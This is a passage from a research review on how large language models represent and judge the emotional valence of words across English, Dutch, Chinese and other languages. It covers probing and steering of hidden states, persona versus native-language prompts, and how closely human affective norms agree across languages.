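They also conclude that valence becomes easier to decode in deeper layers. In Llama's English condition, accuracy rose from 0.48 at layer 1 to 0.91 at layer 10. They don't specify which token's hidden states they recorded, and the rise may depend on that choice. All the English prompts end with the same instruction, so the hidden state at the last token contains information about the word only once the model's layers have carried it there. A probe at layer 1 would therefore perform at chance. At the word itself, valence is available early. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* used the hidden state at the last token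 of each English word, and its match with human ratings was best at layer 6.

### Valence that Qwen's answers don't show

In Qwen's Chinese-only condition, the probe classified more than 85 per cent of the test words correctly, while only 35.5 per cent of the model's answers matched the labels. Yuan and colleagues don't discuss this contrast. Compared with English, the share of matching answers fell by 61 points and the probe's accuracy by about 15 at most, so most of the fall in the answers can't come from a loss of information about valence.

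The probe avoids several problems that affect the answers. It learns its own link between hidden states and labels, so it would do equally well if Qwen always answered "negative" when its hidden states indicated "positive". Unmatched replies don't affect it either. If 85 per cent of Qwen's permitted answers were right, a score of 35.5 per cent would require 1 − 0.355/0.85 = 58 per cent of its replies to be unmatched. Six of the ten answers that Yuan and colleagues printed for this persona are correct, which is consistent with unmatched replies lowering the score, though ten selected examples are weak evidence.

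A model can also favour one answer whatever the question. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model that answered "yes" to every question about validity and so scored exactly 50 per cent. The difference between its scores for "yes" and "no" before answering still separated valid from invalid items well (0.887, where 1 is perfect). Llama's Dutch–English condition could be a similar case, where 49.67 per cent of answers were correct but a probe reached 0.78.

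When a probe succeeds where a model's answer fails, the model hasn't necessarily lost the information on the way to its output. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives a small example, which can be applied to valence. Suppose a model always gives the answer "negative" a score of 0, and gives "positive" a score of −1 for pleasant words and −2 for unpleasant ones. It chooses the higher score, so it always answers "negative", but the score for "positive" is enough to label every word correctly. Ravulapalli and Chadha also tested a small, fully trained model on matching items to names, and found that its hidden states predicted the right choice no better than its scores did.

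Large gaps between probes and answers are common in other fields. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a smaller Qwen2.5 model mentioned only 45.1 per cent of the hazards in a set of medical cases, while a linear probe on its hidden states ranked a randomly chosen hazardous case above a harmless one 98.2 per cent of the time. These percentages measure different things, since a model could rank the cases almost perfectly and still miss half the hazards if its threshold for reporting them were too high. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) avoids this problem by using a probe to pick one of 30 answers that a model had generated. For some kinds of error, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points.

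For word valence, the simplest check is to compare the model's scores for the two permitted answers for each word. This would avoid the problem of unmatched replies and show any general preference for one label. If Qwen's scores in Chinese were as accurate as the probe, the low result would come from the last step, in which the model picks and words its reply.

Qwen's Dutch–English condition shows the opposite gap, which is harder to explain. Its answers were right 67.5 per cent of the time, but the probe at the deepest layer was right only about 54 per cent. A model computes the first token of its answer from the deepest layer's hidden state at the end of the prompt, so that state must contain enough information to do at least as well as the answers. Either the probe missed some of that information, or Yuan and colleagues recorded the hidden state at a different token. In both cases, a low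 probe score is poor evidence that the model encodes valence weakly.

### How much weight the accuracy figures can bear

The test sets were small. A fifth of the 1,034 words listed is 207, and a fifth of the 600 that the answer scores imply is 120. The standard error of an accuracy *p* measured on *n* words is

SE = √[*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*]

For *p* = 0.74, this gives a standard error of √(0.74 × 0.26 / 120) = 0.040 with 120 words and √(0.74 × 0.26 / 207) = 0.030 with 207. The true accuracy could easily be 6 to 8 points higher or lower. Llama's difference between 0.74 and 0.90 is still more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The differences between monolingual and bilingual personas (0.74 against 0.78, and 0.90 against 0.92) are small enough that chance could easily explain them. The peaks also tend to overstate accuracy slightly, because each is the highest of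 several noisy figures.

Yuan and colleagues don't explain why the probe's input size is 512. Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026), in *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages*, report hidden states of 2,560 to 3,072 numbers for models with only 3 or 4 billion parameters, and Llama and Qwen are about twenty times larger. Yuan and colleagues may have compressed the hidden states, kept only some of the numbers, or misprinted the figure. Compression could remove more valence information in one condition than in another, and might explain why the probe did worse than Qwen's own answers.

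They also describe valence as "linearly decodable", which their probe can't show. A linear probe uses a single weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. Their network has an intermediate layer with a function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and this lets it find patterns that no weighted sum can. Suppose hidden states have two numbers, *x* and *y*, with pleasant words at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and unpleasant words at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). With any weights, the sums for the two pleasant words are opposites and average zero, and so do the sums for the two unpleasant ones. No cut-off can then put both pleasant words on one side and both unpleasant words on the other. But two ReLU units can separate them:

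max(0, *x* + *y*) + max(0, −*x* − *y*)

This equals 2 for both pleasant words and 0 for both unpleasant ones. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* found a direction that tracks valence in English, so valence is probably encoded linearly in that language. Yuan and colleagues would need to repeat the test with a linear probe for the Dutch and Chinese conditions. Researchers disagree about how complex a probe should be, so *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) reports results for both simple and complex probes.

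### Is the probe reading valence or something else?

A probe with 512 inputs and 256 intermediate units has about 132,000 adjustable weights, and Yuan and colleagues trained it on between 480 and 827 words. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for such powerful probes in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). In a control task, researchers give each word a random label and train the same probe to predict it. The difference between the two results is the probe's selectivity:

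selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

If a probe predicts random labels nearly as well as real ones, its accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence about the model. Hewitt and Liang found that, in identifying parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than multilayer probes of similar accuracy, meaning that their accuracy dropped more when the labels were random.

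Control tasks work well for parts of speech because the same word occurs many times in a text. A probe can learn the random label "noun" for *walk* in training and apply it when *walk* appears in the test. In a list of rated words, each word appears only once. The random labels of the test words are therefore absent from training, so any probe would score about 50 per cent on the control task, and selectivity would be accuracy minus 50 percentage points. Wu and colleagues used a related check for their word ratings, shuffling the ratings 10,000 times to find the correlations expected by chance. This rules out luck, but a predictor could still rely on some other property of the words.

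The main alternative explanation is that the probe detects topic rather than valence. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) warns that a probe for grammatical category may succeed by recognising individual words. A valence probe can't do exactly this when tested on new words, but it can use their similarity to words it was trained on. If the training list contains *cancer* and *fever*, the probe can label *ulcer* as negative because it is a medical word. Hidden states carry information about topic, and topic is related to valence. A better control would therefore give whole topics random labels, for example by making all illnesses "positive" and all foods "negative". If a probe learned these labels as easily as the real ones, its success with the real ones could be due to topic. Another option is to leave whole topics out of the training set. Yuan and colleagues report neither check.

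### Using one probe in several languages

When researchers train a separate probe for each language, good accuracy in both doesn't show that the model represents valence the same way in both, because the probes may use quite different parts of the hidden state. Yuan and colleagues mention training separate probes only for each layer and task, but their results read as if they also trained one for each persona. If so, the results show how well a new probe can recover valence under each persona, but not whether the personas change how the model represents it.

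Training a probe in one language and testing it in another shows directly whether the representation changes with the language. The best example for word ratings is the autoencoder study by Wu and colleagues, in which prediction worked between English and Chinese, but less well than within each language. Nobody appears to have done this with the prompts used by Yuan and colleagues. It would mean training a probe on *restaurant* and the other Dutch words in a Dutch question, then applying it to the same words in a Chinese question. A large fall in accuracy would show that the prompt language had changed the representation, even if a new probe trained on the Chinese question could still recover the valence.

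A failed transfer can also result from an unreliable probe. Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, measured how much sentiment directions depend on the texts used to compute them. They collected 100 pairs of messages in English, Hausa and Yoruba, each pair with one pleased and one annoyed message on the same topic. For each of four models, they split the topics into two halves, computed a direction from each half and measured the cosine between the two directions.

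| Language | Cosine between halves (range over four models) |
|---|---|
| English | 0.737 to 0.870 |
| Hausa | 0.589 to 0.762 |
| Yoruba | 0.101 to 0.399 |

English ranked first and Yoruba last in all 77 comparisons that gave a result for every language. Probes still predicted the sentiment of Yoruba messages better than chance. In one model they were right 62.5 per cent of the time, although the two halves of the texts gave almost unrelated directions (cosine 0.101). A probe can therefore score above chance even if another sample of texts would not reproduce its direction.

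Noise lowers the cosine between two directions in the same way as it lowers the correlation between two sets of ratings. Said and colleagues adapt the usual formula to estimate the cosine expected when the true directions are identical. With *r*₁ and *r*₂ as the cosines between halves for two sets of texts, it is

expected cosine = √[*g*(*r*₁) × *g*(*r*₂)], where *g*(*r*) = 2*r* / (1 + *r*)

With values of 0.80 for English and 0.25 for Yoruba, identical directions would have an expected cosine of √(0.89 × 0.40) = 0.60. Said and colleagues caution that the formula's assumptions may not hold for hidden states. Still, noise could partly explain low values such as the cosine of 0.16 that Radwan and colleagues found between English and French, especially as they computed each direction from only nine stories.

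### Changing the hidden states

Researchers test whether a model uses the information a probe finds by steering the model along the valence direction and checking whether its output changes.

In English, steering a model along the valence direction changes the valence of its text. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* added this direction to the hidden states while a model continued neutral stories and answered factual questions. On a scale from 1 to 5, the valence of the text rose by 0.75 when the model was steered one way and fell by 0.73 when it was steered the other way.

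Laurent and colleagues extended the method to 11 languages. They computed a steering direction from English words with very high or very low valence ratings, and added selected parts of it while a model continued sentences such as "He turned on the computer". They counted a continuation as a success if it stayed in the language of the prompt and GPT-4.1 judged that it had the intended tone. The table gives success rates for some of the languages.

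| Language | Gemma 3 4B (%) | Qwen3 4B (%) | Llama 3.2 3B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95.0 | 44.5 | 66.4 |
| German | 90.7 | 45.4 | 53.8 |
| Chinese | 86.8 | 53.4 | 34.3 |
| Hausa | 54.6 | 1.8 | 9.3 |
| Javanese | 37.8 | 10.2 | 4.7 |

A direction built only from English words changed the tone of German and Chinese text in all three models, and in Qwen it worked better in Chinese than in English. This is good evidence that these models share at least part of their valence representation across languages. The low figures for Javanese partly reflect the models' trouble writing the language. In Gemma, 62.5 per cent of the Javanese continuations had the intended tone, but a third of them weren't in Javanese. Laurent and colleagues also ran a control in Hausa, using a direction built from all 11 languages. Changing the selected parts of Gemma's hidden states gave the intended tone 66 per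 cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for the same number of randomly chosen parts in the same layers.

Laurent and colleagues also report that the directions from different languages are nearly parallel, with cosines between English and Javanese of 0.91 to 0.98. These figures are less convincing than the steering because they averaged over all the tokens in a word. Said and colleagues found that this can produce a direction that reflects length. In one Yoruba case, the two halves agreed at 0.943, but the direction was almost identical to one that separated long messages from short ones. If pleasant and unpleasant words differ in token count, word length could make the directions look alike in every language.

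The study can't show whether the models' associations are those of English speakers, because its word lists for other languages are translations from English that keep the English ratings. Laurent and colleagues warn that this builds an English idea of sentiment into the method. The study also tests how models write, not how they judge words. The steering experiments of Reichman and colleagues come closer to testing judgement, because they changed the emotion a model assigned to a text, but they used emotion categories and whole texts. An equivalent test for single words would reverse the valence direction while Qwen answers a question about *vogel*, and check whether its answer also reverses.

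### Is valence encoded more strongly in English?

Yuan and colleagues' probes predicted English speakers' valence labels for English words in English prompts with almost no mistakes, so both models encode the valence of these words clearly. As with the models' answers, the study has no results for Dutch words in Dutch prompts or Chinese words in Chinese prompts, so it can't show that the encoding is stronger in English than in either language. Wu and colleagues' emotion classifier did at least as well on Chinese words as on English ones in most tests, which gives some reason to doubt that the encoding would be much weaker in Chinese.

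There is better evidence for an English advantage over languages with much less training text. Sentiment directions were more reproducible in English than in Hausa or Yoruba in every model Said and colleagues tested. But their texts were whole messages by only three writers per language, so differences between the writers may explain some of the gap.

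## Whether writing in a language and assigning a native-speaker persona have the same effect

A researcher who wants a "Korean" answer from a language model can write to it in Korean, or tell it in English that it is a native Korean speaker. The second method is easier because nobody has to translate the answers. Some studies, such as the experiment with Dutch and Chinese personas, do both at once, so their results can't show which change mattered.

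The two methods probably differ in their effects. When a model writes in Korean, it draws on patterns from Korean text, most of it written by Korean speakers. When it plays a Korean speaker in English, it may draw more on English texts about Koreans, including stereotypes. To separate the two effects, a study can start from a plain English prompt. Adding the persona shows the effect of the persona, and translating the prompt into Korean shows the effect of the language. Using a Korean prompt with the persona then shows whether the combined effect equals the sum of the two.

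### Advice in 13 languages

*Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (Won and Hu, 2026) makes the most direct comparison. Won and Hu took 600 questions from an English-language advice forum, 150 each about work, friends, relationships and family. One person, for example, wanted a father-in-law to stop entering the house unannounced. They machine-translated the questions into 12 other languages, including Japanese, Arabic, Dutch and Spanish. Eight models answered them: GPT-5.5, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6, three versions of Google's Gemma 4 and two of Alibaba's Qwen3.6.

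In the native-language condition, the model received the question in, for example, Korean and answered in Korean. A second prompt then asked for an English translation of the answer. In the persona condition, the model received the original English question with the sentence "You are a native Korean speaker" and answered in English. Two other conditions help identify the source of any difference. In one, the model answered an English question that had been translated into Korean and back. In the other, it read the Korean question but answered in English. The study did not test a Korean question together with a Korean persona.

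GPT-4o then rated the style of each answer from 1 to 5 on scales that included emotional expressiveness and social attunement, which means attention to people's feelings and relationships. Won and Hu measured positive tone with LIWC, a program that counts words from fixed lists. The table gives the average difference from the models' answers to the original English questions, in standard deviations.

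| Condition | Emotional expressiveness | Social attunement | Positive tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question translated and back, answer in English | −0.03 | −0.07 | +0.01 |
| Question in the other language, answer in English | −0.07 | −0.12 | +0.08 |
| Question and answer in the other language | −0.30 | −0.38 | 0.00 |
| English question with native-speaker persona | −0.48 | −0.59 | +0.18 |

Answers written with the persona were 0.18 standard deviations more positive in tone than answers written in the native language, but 0.18 less expressive and 0.20 less attuned. These differences are small, and they are statistically significant partly because the comparison has 4,800 pairs, one for each combination of question and model. Both methods made the answers less expressive than plain English ones, but answering in English as a native speaker of Korean, for example, reduced expressiveness more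 than answering in Korean did.

An answer can be more positive in tone without being more emotional, because the program scores tone only by which words appear. When asked about financial inequality in a relationship, the smallest Gemma model began its Dutch answer by mentioning tension, insecurity and conflict. The English translation of that answer scored 1 for positive tone. With the Dutch persona, the model recommended open and honest communication, and that answer scored 55. GPT-4o gave both answers the same rating for expressiveness.

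The persona's effect on expressiveness also depended little on the language it named. The persona lowered expressiveness by 0.45 to 0.51 in every group of languages, whereas writing in the language lowered it by 0.40 for Japanese, Korean and Chinese and by 0.20 for Spanish, Italian and Portuguese. Much of the persona's effect may therefore come from assigning any native-speaker persona, regardless of language. A prompt that began "You are a native English speaker" would test this, but Won and Hu didn't include one.

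### Different results in different models

The averages hide large differences between models. The table gives each model's change from its own English answers, first for writing in the other language and then for the persona.

| Model | Expressiveness, writing | Expressiveness, persona | Positive tone, writing | Positive tone, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.16 | −0.10 | +0.10 | +0.04 |
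| GPT-5.5 | −0.42 | −0.17 | −0.02 | +0.07 |
| GPT-4o | −0.15 | −0.72 | +0.02 | +0.28 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | −0.36 | −0.58 | −0.02 | +0.26 |
| Gemma 4 26B | −0.37 | −0.55 | 0.00 | +0.19 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.36 | −0.77 | +0.01 | +0.32 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | −0.51 | −0.71 | −0.22 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | −0.07 | −0.24 | +0.13 | +0.30 |

In six of the eight models, the persona lowered expressiveness more than writing in the language did. In GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, it lowered both expressiveness and social attunement less. The difference is large for GPT-5.5, whose attunement was 0.71 lower when it wrote in another language but only 0.26 lower with the persona. Won and Hu describe the overall pattern as broadly consistent across models, but on these two measures it doesn't hold for the two most advanced models they tested. Five of the eight models are from the Gemma and Qwen families, so those families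 make up most of the average.

The difference in positive tone is more consistent. The persona gave a more positive tone than native-language generation in every model except Claude Opus 4.6. The two methods had different effects on at least one measure in every model, so one can't replace the other.

### Other differences between the two prompts

The persona may not be the only reason for these results. According to the paper's template, every prompt included an instruction to give only a direct answer, without explanation. But the appendix lists the exact instructions in each language, and the Dutch one for answering is just *Beantwoord* ("Answer"). The list seems to give the full wording, since the instruction for translating includes a request not to explain. If so, only the persona prompts, not the native-language ones, included a request for brevity.

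A shorter answer has less room for sympathy or practical detail. Won and Hu also rated how much each answer helped the user plan and carry out a course of action, and answers given with the persona scored 0.44 standard deviations lower than those generated in the native language. In a printed example, Gemma's answer with a German persona has about 70 words, while the translation of its German answer has more than 100 before the excerpt ends. The study didn't measure answer length. Comparing answers of similar length would show how much of the difference remains.

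Translation is another possible cause. When the model read the question in another language but answered in English, its style changed only slightly. Most of the effect of native-language generation appeared when the model also wrote in that language and its answer was then translated. The models may express less emotion in Korean, or the translation may remove some of it. Won and Hu could test this by translating the English answers into Korean and back and measuring how much expressiveness they lose.

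Other checks support the main results. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, agreed with GPT-4o on the direction of all five average differences in style. When Won and Hu kept only the 56 per cent of translated questions that were closest to the originals, 59 of 60 differences in style kept their direction. The wording of the persona mattered more, as the persona lowered expressiveness and attunement less when the prompt described a native speaker "who currently uses that language".

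Won and Hu warn that their results describe the models, not real communities of speakers, because they didn't check either method against those speakers' answers. An answer GPT-5.5 writes in Korean may be no closer to what Koreans would advise than one it writes in English while imitating a Korean speaker.

### Choosing what to do

Won and Hu also asked the models to choose one of three actions for each dilemma: confrontation, disengagement or redirection (a less direct approach, such as asking someone to mediate). The request to choose and the three labels were always in English, so the answers needed no translation and their length can't explain the results.

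The models chose confrontation 34.1 per cent of the time when the dilemma was in English. The share fell to 28.8 per cent with native-language prompts and to 32.3 per cent with a native-speaker persona. Translating the dilemma into the other language and back gave 35.4 per cent, so a loss of meaning in translation doesn't explain the fall. The persona moved the choices in the same direction as the language, but about a third as far.

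Unlike in the style ratings, the persona reproduced some differences between languages. With native-language prompts, the models chose confrontation least often for the East Asian languages (23.0 per cent) and most often for the Germanic ones (34.1 per cent). The order was the same with the persona, with rates of 28.0 per cent for the East Asian languages and 37.0 per cent for the Germanic ones. The models therefore seem to connect the name of a language with some of the choices they make in that language.

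Claude Opus 4.6 was the most sensitive to language. It chose confrontation 38.4 per cent of the time when the dilemma was translated out of English and back, 30.4 per cent with the persona, and 19.3 per cent with native-language prompts. Yet it was among the models whose style ratings changed least. So a model can keep much the same style in two languages and still recommend different actions.

This is the study's best evidence that language can change a judgement. It was mainly the language of the dilemma that changed, since the request to choose stayed in English. The equivalent in an experiment on single words would be to translate the words and keep most of the prompt in English.

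### Naming a country instead of a native speaker

Belay and colleagues tested all four combinations of language and identity, although their prompts named a country ("You live in Germany") instead of assigning a native-speaker persona. In the examples they give, adding such a sentence to a prompt in the local language raised agreement with local people by 1 percentage point for GPT-4 in Spanish, 9 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Amharic and 21 for GPT-4 in Hindi. They conclude that language alone isn't a reliable cue to which culture a model should apply.

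GPT-4 matched Indian answers 40 per cent of the time when the Hindi prompt named India and, by implication, about 19 per cent when it didn't. Guessing evenly among the six possible answers would give 17 per cent. The sentence naming India can't have improved the model's Hindi, so poor understanding of the language doesn't explain the low score. Knowledge of Indian customs may explain part of the gain. The sentence may also have made GPT-4 more willing to answer, because it casts the model as a person and the question is about how "you" would feel.

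*Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) found no such effect on a different task. The researchers asked models for appraisals, which are judgements about the situation that gives rise to an emotion, and then added personas from the United States, Mexico, Nigeria, Denmark and Japan in 22,950 additional prompts. They compared the appraisals with and without a persona using maximum mean discrepancy, a measure that is zero when two sets of results have the same distribution, and found no statistically significant difference in any model.

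These results are compatible because the tasks differ. Belay and colleagues chose situations in which customs vary, such as tipping, so knowing the country helps. The persona's nationality is less useful for judging what makes people angry or proud in general. It is probably also less useful for judging the valence of most words, since speakers of different languages largely agree on it.

### Ideal feelings in English and Chinese

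*Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* kept the persona the same and changed the prompt language. The researchers asked GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5, from the Chinese company Baidu, to imagine being "a person", without naming a nationality or a language. The models then rated how often they would ideally like to have each of 39 feelings. The researchers ran the prompt 100 times for each model in each of two languages. In a separate task, the models described their ideal state in their own words, and two other models counted the emotional words.

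| Measure | English prompts | Chinese prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of excited, pleasant feelings | 4.52 | 4.12 |
| Average rating of calm, pleasant feelings | 4.93 | 4.72 |
| Words for excited feelings per description | 1.50 | 0.44 |
| Words for calm feelings per description | 2.83 | 1.90 |

In earlier research, Americans rated excited feelings higher than Chinese participants did, and calm feelings lower. If the prompt language made a model adopt the culture of its speakers, English prompts should raise the model's ratings of excited feelings and lower its ratings of calm ones. Instead they raised both, which fits the paper's "intensity bias" better than a switch between American and Chinese preferences.

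There may still be a smaller cultural difference within the general increase. Subtracting the calm rating from the excited one removes any tendency to give higher numbers across the board. The difference is −0.41 in English and −0.60 in Chinese, so excited feelings are rated closer to calm ones in English, as expected if the models follow the human pattern. However, the calm rating could rise by at most 0.28 from its Chinese level before reaching the maximum of 5, and this limit alone could have produced the smaller gap in English.

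The word counts do not have this limit. Words for excited feelings make up 35 per cent of the pleasant words in the English descriptions (1.50 out of 4.33) and 19 per cent in the Chinese ones (0.44 out of 2.34). This again matches the human pattern, but nearly all of the difference between the languages comes from ERNIE. GPT-4o used an average of only 0.06 such words per description over both languages, so its English average can be at most 0.12, and ERNIE's averages must be about 2.9 in English and 0.8 in Chinese. Because the result depends on one model, it is weak evidence about language models in general.

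The maximum rating of 5 also limits the comparison, because ERNIE gave calm feelings an average of exactly 5.00 in all 100 runs with English prompts. The researchers attribute this to training that makes chatbots relentlessly positive, which they call a "service persona". This is plausible, but testing it would require a version of the model without that training. Ratings of unpleasant feelings such as sadness would also be useful. If English prompts raised those too, the models would simply be giving higher numbers in English.

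The published statistics are mostly consistent with each other. With 200 runs in each language, the effect size should be about a tenth of the test statistic *t*, as it is here (0.93 for *t* = −9.30 and 0.92 for *t* = −9.17). The averages for the two languages also agree with those for the two models. One *p*-value, for a task on drawing landscapes, is given as 0.96, but *t* = −1.67 corresponds to about 0.096. This looks like a misprint and doesn't affect the results on emotion.

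Running one prompt a hundred times, unlike testing a hundred people, shows only how much a model's answers vary by chance. It doesn't show how the answers would change with another translation or wording of the question. The researchers used one wording per task in each language, so part of the difference they attribute to Chinese could come from the Chinese sentence they chose.

### Why English instructions often give better scores

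Other studies change the language of the instruction and score the answers against human labels. In *Tears or Cheers?*, Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026) wrote short scenes and asked what the person in them would feel. Their dataset has 1,166 text-only scenes and 400 with pictures, each in seven languages. At least five native speakers of each language labelled the scenes, choosing from 14 emotions. The researchers selected scenes on which they expected cultures to differ. For example, when relatives greet each other with kisses on the cheek, Arabic, Hindi and Swahili speakers chose happiness, while Chinese and Japanese speakers chose embarrassment.

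Dai and colleagues tested two of their 17 models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-VL-8B, with different combinations of prompt language and scene language. English prompts generally gave the best scores, and matching the prompt to the language of the scene didn't reliably improve them. On Japanese scenes with pictures, Gemma agreed with Japanese speakers 44.1 per cent of the time with English prompts, 39.3 per cent with Arabic ones and 30.5 per cent with Japanese ones. Dai and colleagues suggest that a matching prompt may bring out stereotypes, or that the models reason through English, but their experiment doesn't test either idea.

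A simpler explanation is that the model follows the instruction less well in some languages. Suppose that it understands the task for a share *k* of the scenes, where its accuracy is *a*, and guesses on the rest with accuracy *g*:

score = *k* × *a* + (1 − *k*) × *g*

With 14 options, *g* is about 0.07. If Gemma understood every English prompt, *a* would be 0.44. If it also judged emotions equally well with both prompts, *k* would have to be 0.63 to produce its Japanese score of 0.30. The Japanese score could therefore be lower without any change in how the model judges emotion.

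This exact explanation is unlikely for Gemma in Japanese, because the instruction was the same for every scene, and a model that understood it for one scene should have understood it for the next. Dai and colleagues also translated the answer options, which are a more likely source of trouble. In the Japanese prompt, for example, "amusement" became *tanoshimi*, which means enjoyment or something to look forward to. A model could judge a scene the same way with both prompts and still choose a different option.

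With 400 scenes, every percentage should be a multiple of 0.25, but Gemma's exact scores are 44.14, 39.30 and 30.46. They must be based on some other number of scenes, perhaps because the researchers left out replies that they couldn't match to an option. If they left out more replies in one prompt language than in another, the scores cover different sets of scenes. That alone probably doesn't explain the gap of nearly 14 points between English and Japanese prompts.

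English instructions also usually gave better scores in *BRIGHTER*, but wording alone affected the scores as well. The researchers tested three versions of the same English instruction on English texts. Llama 3.3 70B scored between 62.1 and 66.3 out of 100, Mixtral 8x7B between 59.4 and 64.6, and Dolly, the weakest model, between 36.5 and 44.5. Translating an instruction also changes its wording, so a gap of four or five points between languages may have nothing to do with language. Researchers can account for this by testing several wordings in each language.

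Accuracy against a single set of labels can't show whether a model misunderstood the instruction or the emotional content changed. Distinguishing the two requires ratings from speakers of both languages, as in the comparison of English and Korean emotion words. For the narrower problem of choosing a prompt language, *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* advises researchers to compare each prompt's results with a set of human ratings.

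### From advice and stories to single words

Of the studies that change the prompt's language or assign a native-speaker persona, only the one by Yuan and colleagues measures word valence, and its design doesn't separate their effects. Won and Hu measured the style of advice and the choice of an action. Dai and colleagues and Belay and colleagues asked what people would feel in a situation, and *BRIGHTER* concerns what the writer of a text felt. The ratings of ideal feelings come closest to word valence, because the model gives a number to each named feeling. But the number measures how often one would want the feeling rather than how pleasant it is, and people may find excitement very pleasant without wanting it every day.

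The results on style are the weakest evidence about valence. A model could give *funeral* and *wedding* the same ratings in Korean as in English and still write more reserved advice in Korean, because it has learned that Korean advice is usually more reserved. The persona's more positive tone could likewise come from its choice of words, without any change in how pleasant the model rates them. Studies of situations come closer to measuring valence, since the model has to make a judgement, but that judgement depends on customs as well as on the meanings of words. Dai and colleagues also selected scenes that people from different cultures were likely to judge differently, so effects on ordinary words could be much smaller.

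The result for choices between actions is the most relevant because, as in a word-rating task, the model reads something and picks one of a few fixed English labels. Changing the language of the dilemma changed these choices about three times as much as naming the language in a persona. If the same holds for words, telling a model in English that it is a native Dutch speaker will change its judgements less than giving it the words in Dutch. Nobody seems to have tested this with words. A test would present the same words in English and in Dutch, with and without the persona, and keep the rest of the prompt in English.

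## Whose ratings count as correct

A model scored against English speakers' ratings, as in Yuan and colleagues' study, loses marks whenever it agrees with Dutch speakers about a word that English speakers rate differently.

### One set of answers, two answer keys

The table below gives invented ratings of six words on a scale from 1 to 9. The model's ratings of the Dutch words are identical to the Dutch speakers' ratings.

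| Word | English speakers | Dutch speakers | Model, Dutch words |
|---|---|---|---|
| war | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| traffic jam | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| silence | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| luxury | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| bicycle | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| vacation | 9 | 7 | 7 |

The model's correlation with the Dutch speakers is 1. With the English speakers, the products sum to 34 and the squares in each column sum to 42, so *r* = 34/42 = 0.81. A model that matches Dutch speakers perfectly therefore scores lower when the English speakers' ratings count as correct.

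If ratings above 5 are labelled positive and those below 5 negative, the model gets all six words right by the Dutch key but only four by the English key, because the English key labels *silence* negative and *luxury* positive. Dutch and English speakers also differ by two points on *bicycle* and *vacation*, but the labels don't show this because all the ratings for both words are above 5.

If a model matched Dutch speakers' ratings perfectly, its correlation with the English norms would equal the correlation between the Dutch and English norms. The less the two groups of speakers agree, the lower such a model would score when the English ratings are treated as correct.

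### How closely speakers of different languages agree

Several studies have translated words from ANEW, collected ratings from native speakers and compared them with the original American ratings. *Mexican Spanish adaptation for the Affective Norms for English Words (ANEW)* (Huerta-Chavez, Llamas-Alonso and Angulo-Chavira, 2025) reports ratings of 1,028 words by 753 Mexicans. *Affective Meaning, Concreteness, and Subjective Frequency Norms for Indonesian Words* (Sianipar, van Groenestijn and Dijkstra, 2016) compares Indonesian, American and Spanish ratings of 637 words. *Valence and Arousal Ratings for 420 Finnish Nouns by Age and Gender* compares ratings of 156 Finnish nouns with the same American and Spanish norms. The table shows the correlations for valence.

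| Native speakers in | With the United States | With Spain |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Spain | 0.91 | – |
| Mexico | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Indonesia | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The Mexican ratings also correlate at 0.92 with Portuguese ratings and 0.94 with Argentine ones. *Nencki Affective Word List (NAWL)*, a Polish adaptation of a German list, reports a correlation of 0.85 between Polish and German speakers, the same as between Dutch and English speakers in the large English norms.

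Two sets of ratings from speakers of the same language usually agree better than sets from speakers of different languages. Buechel, Rücker and Hahn (2020), in *Learning and Evaluating Emotion Lexicons for 91 Languages*, found correlations of 0.98 in Spanish, 0.96 in German, 0.95 in English, 0.94 in Polish and 0.93 in Chinese. Speed and Brysbaert (2023), in *Ratings of valence, arousal, happiness, anger, fear, sadness, disgust, and surprise*, found a correlation of 0.97 in Dutch for 4,044 words that an earlier study had also covered. *A large dataset of semantic ratings and its computational extension* reports a correlation of 0.935 between its Chinese ratings and those of Xu and colleagues. Changing the language therefore lowers the correlation by between a few hundredths and a little over 0.1.

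Noise in the ratings explains little of this, because split-half reliability for valence is 0.96 in the Mexican norms and 0.988 in *Age-Related Differences in Affective Norms for Chinese Words (AANC)*. Imperfect translations and real differences between the groups of raters must account for most of the rest.

These groups differ in more than language. Students at Ghent University in Belgium, aged 18 to 26, rated Speed and Brysbaert's 24,000 Dutch words. Psychology students in Murcia, most of them women, rated the words in *Norms of valence and arousal for 14,031 Spanish words* (Stadthagen-Gonzalez, Imbault and colleagues, 2016). The large English norms come from American internet workers aged 16 to 87. A model's ratings could differ from the Dutch norms because they are closer to those of Americans, or because they are closer to those of people older than 26.

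Men and women also rate words differently in some countries. Mexican men's and women's ratings correlate at 0.94, as closely as Mexican and Argentine ratings do. In Indonesia the correlation is 0.84, about the same as between Indonesian and American ratings. Splitting the raters by gender leaves fewer ratings per word, so noise lowers the Indonesian figure somewhat. Sianipar and colleagues also found less agreement between countries among men than among women. No correlation between countries exceeded 0.75 for men on any of the three scales, while the highest for women was 0.92.

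### How many labels would change

A correlation of 0.90 sounds high, but it leaves room for many different labels. If ratings in both languages follow a bell curve, and each study calls words above its own average positive, the share of words with different labels is

share = arccos(*r*) / π

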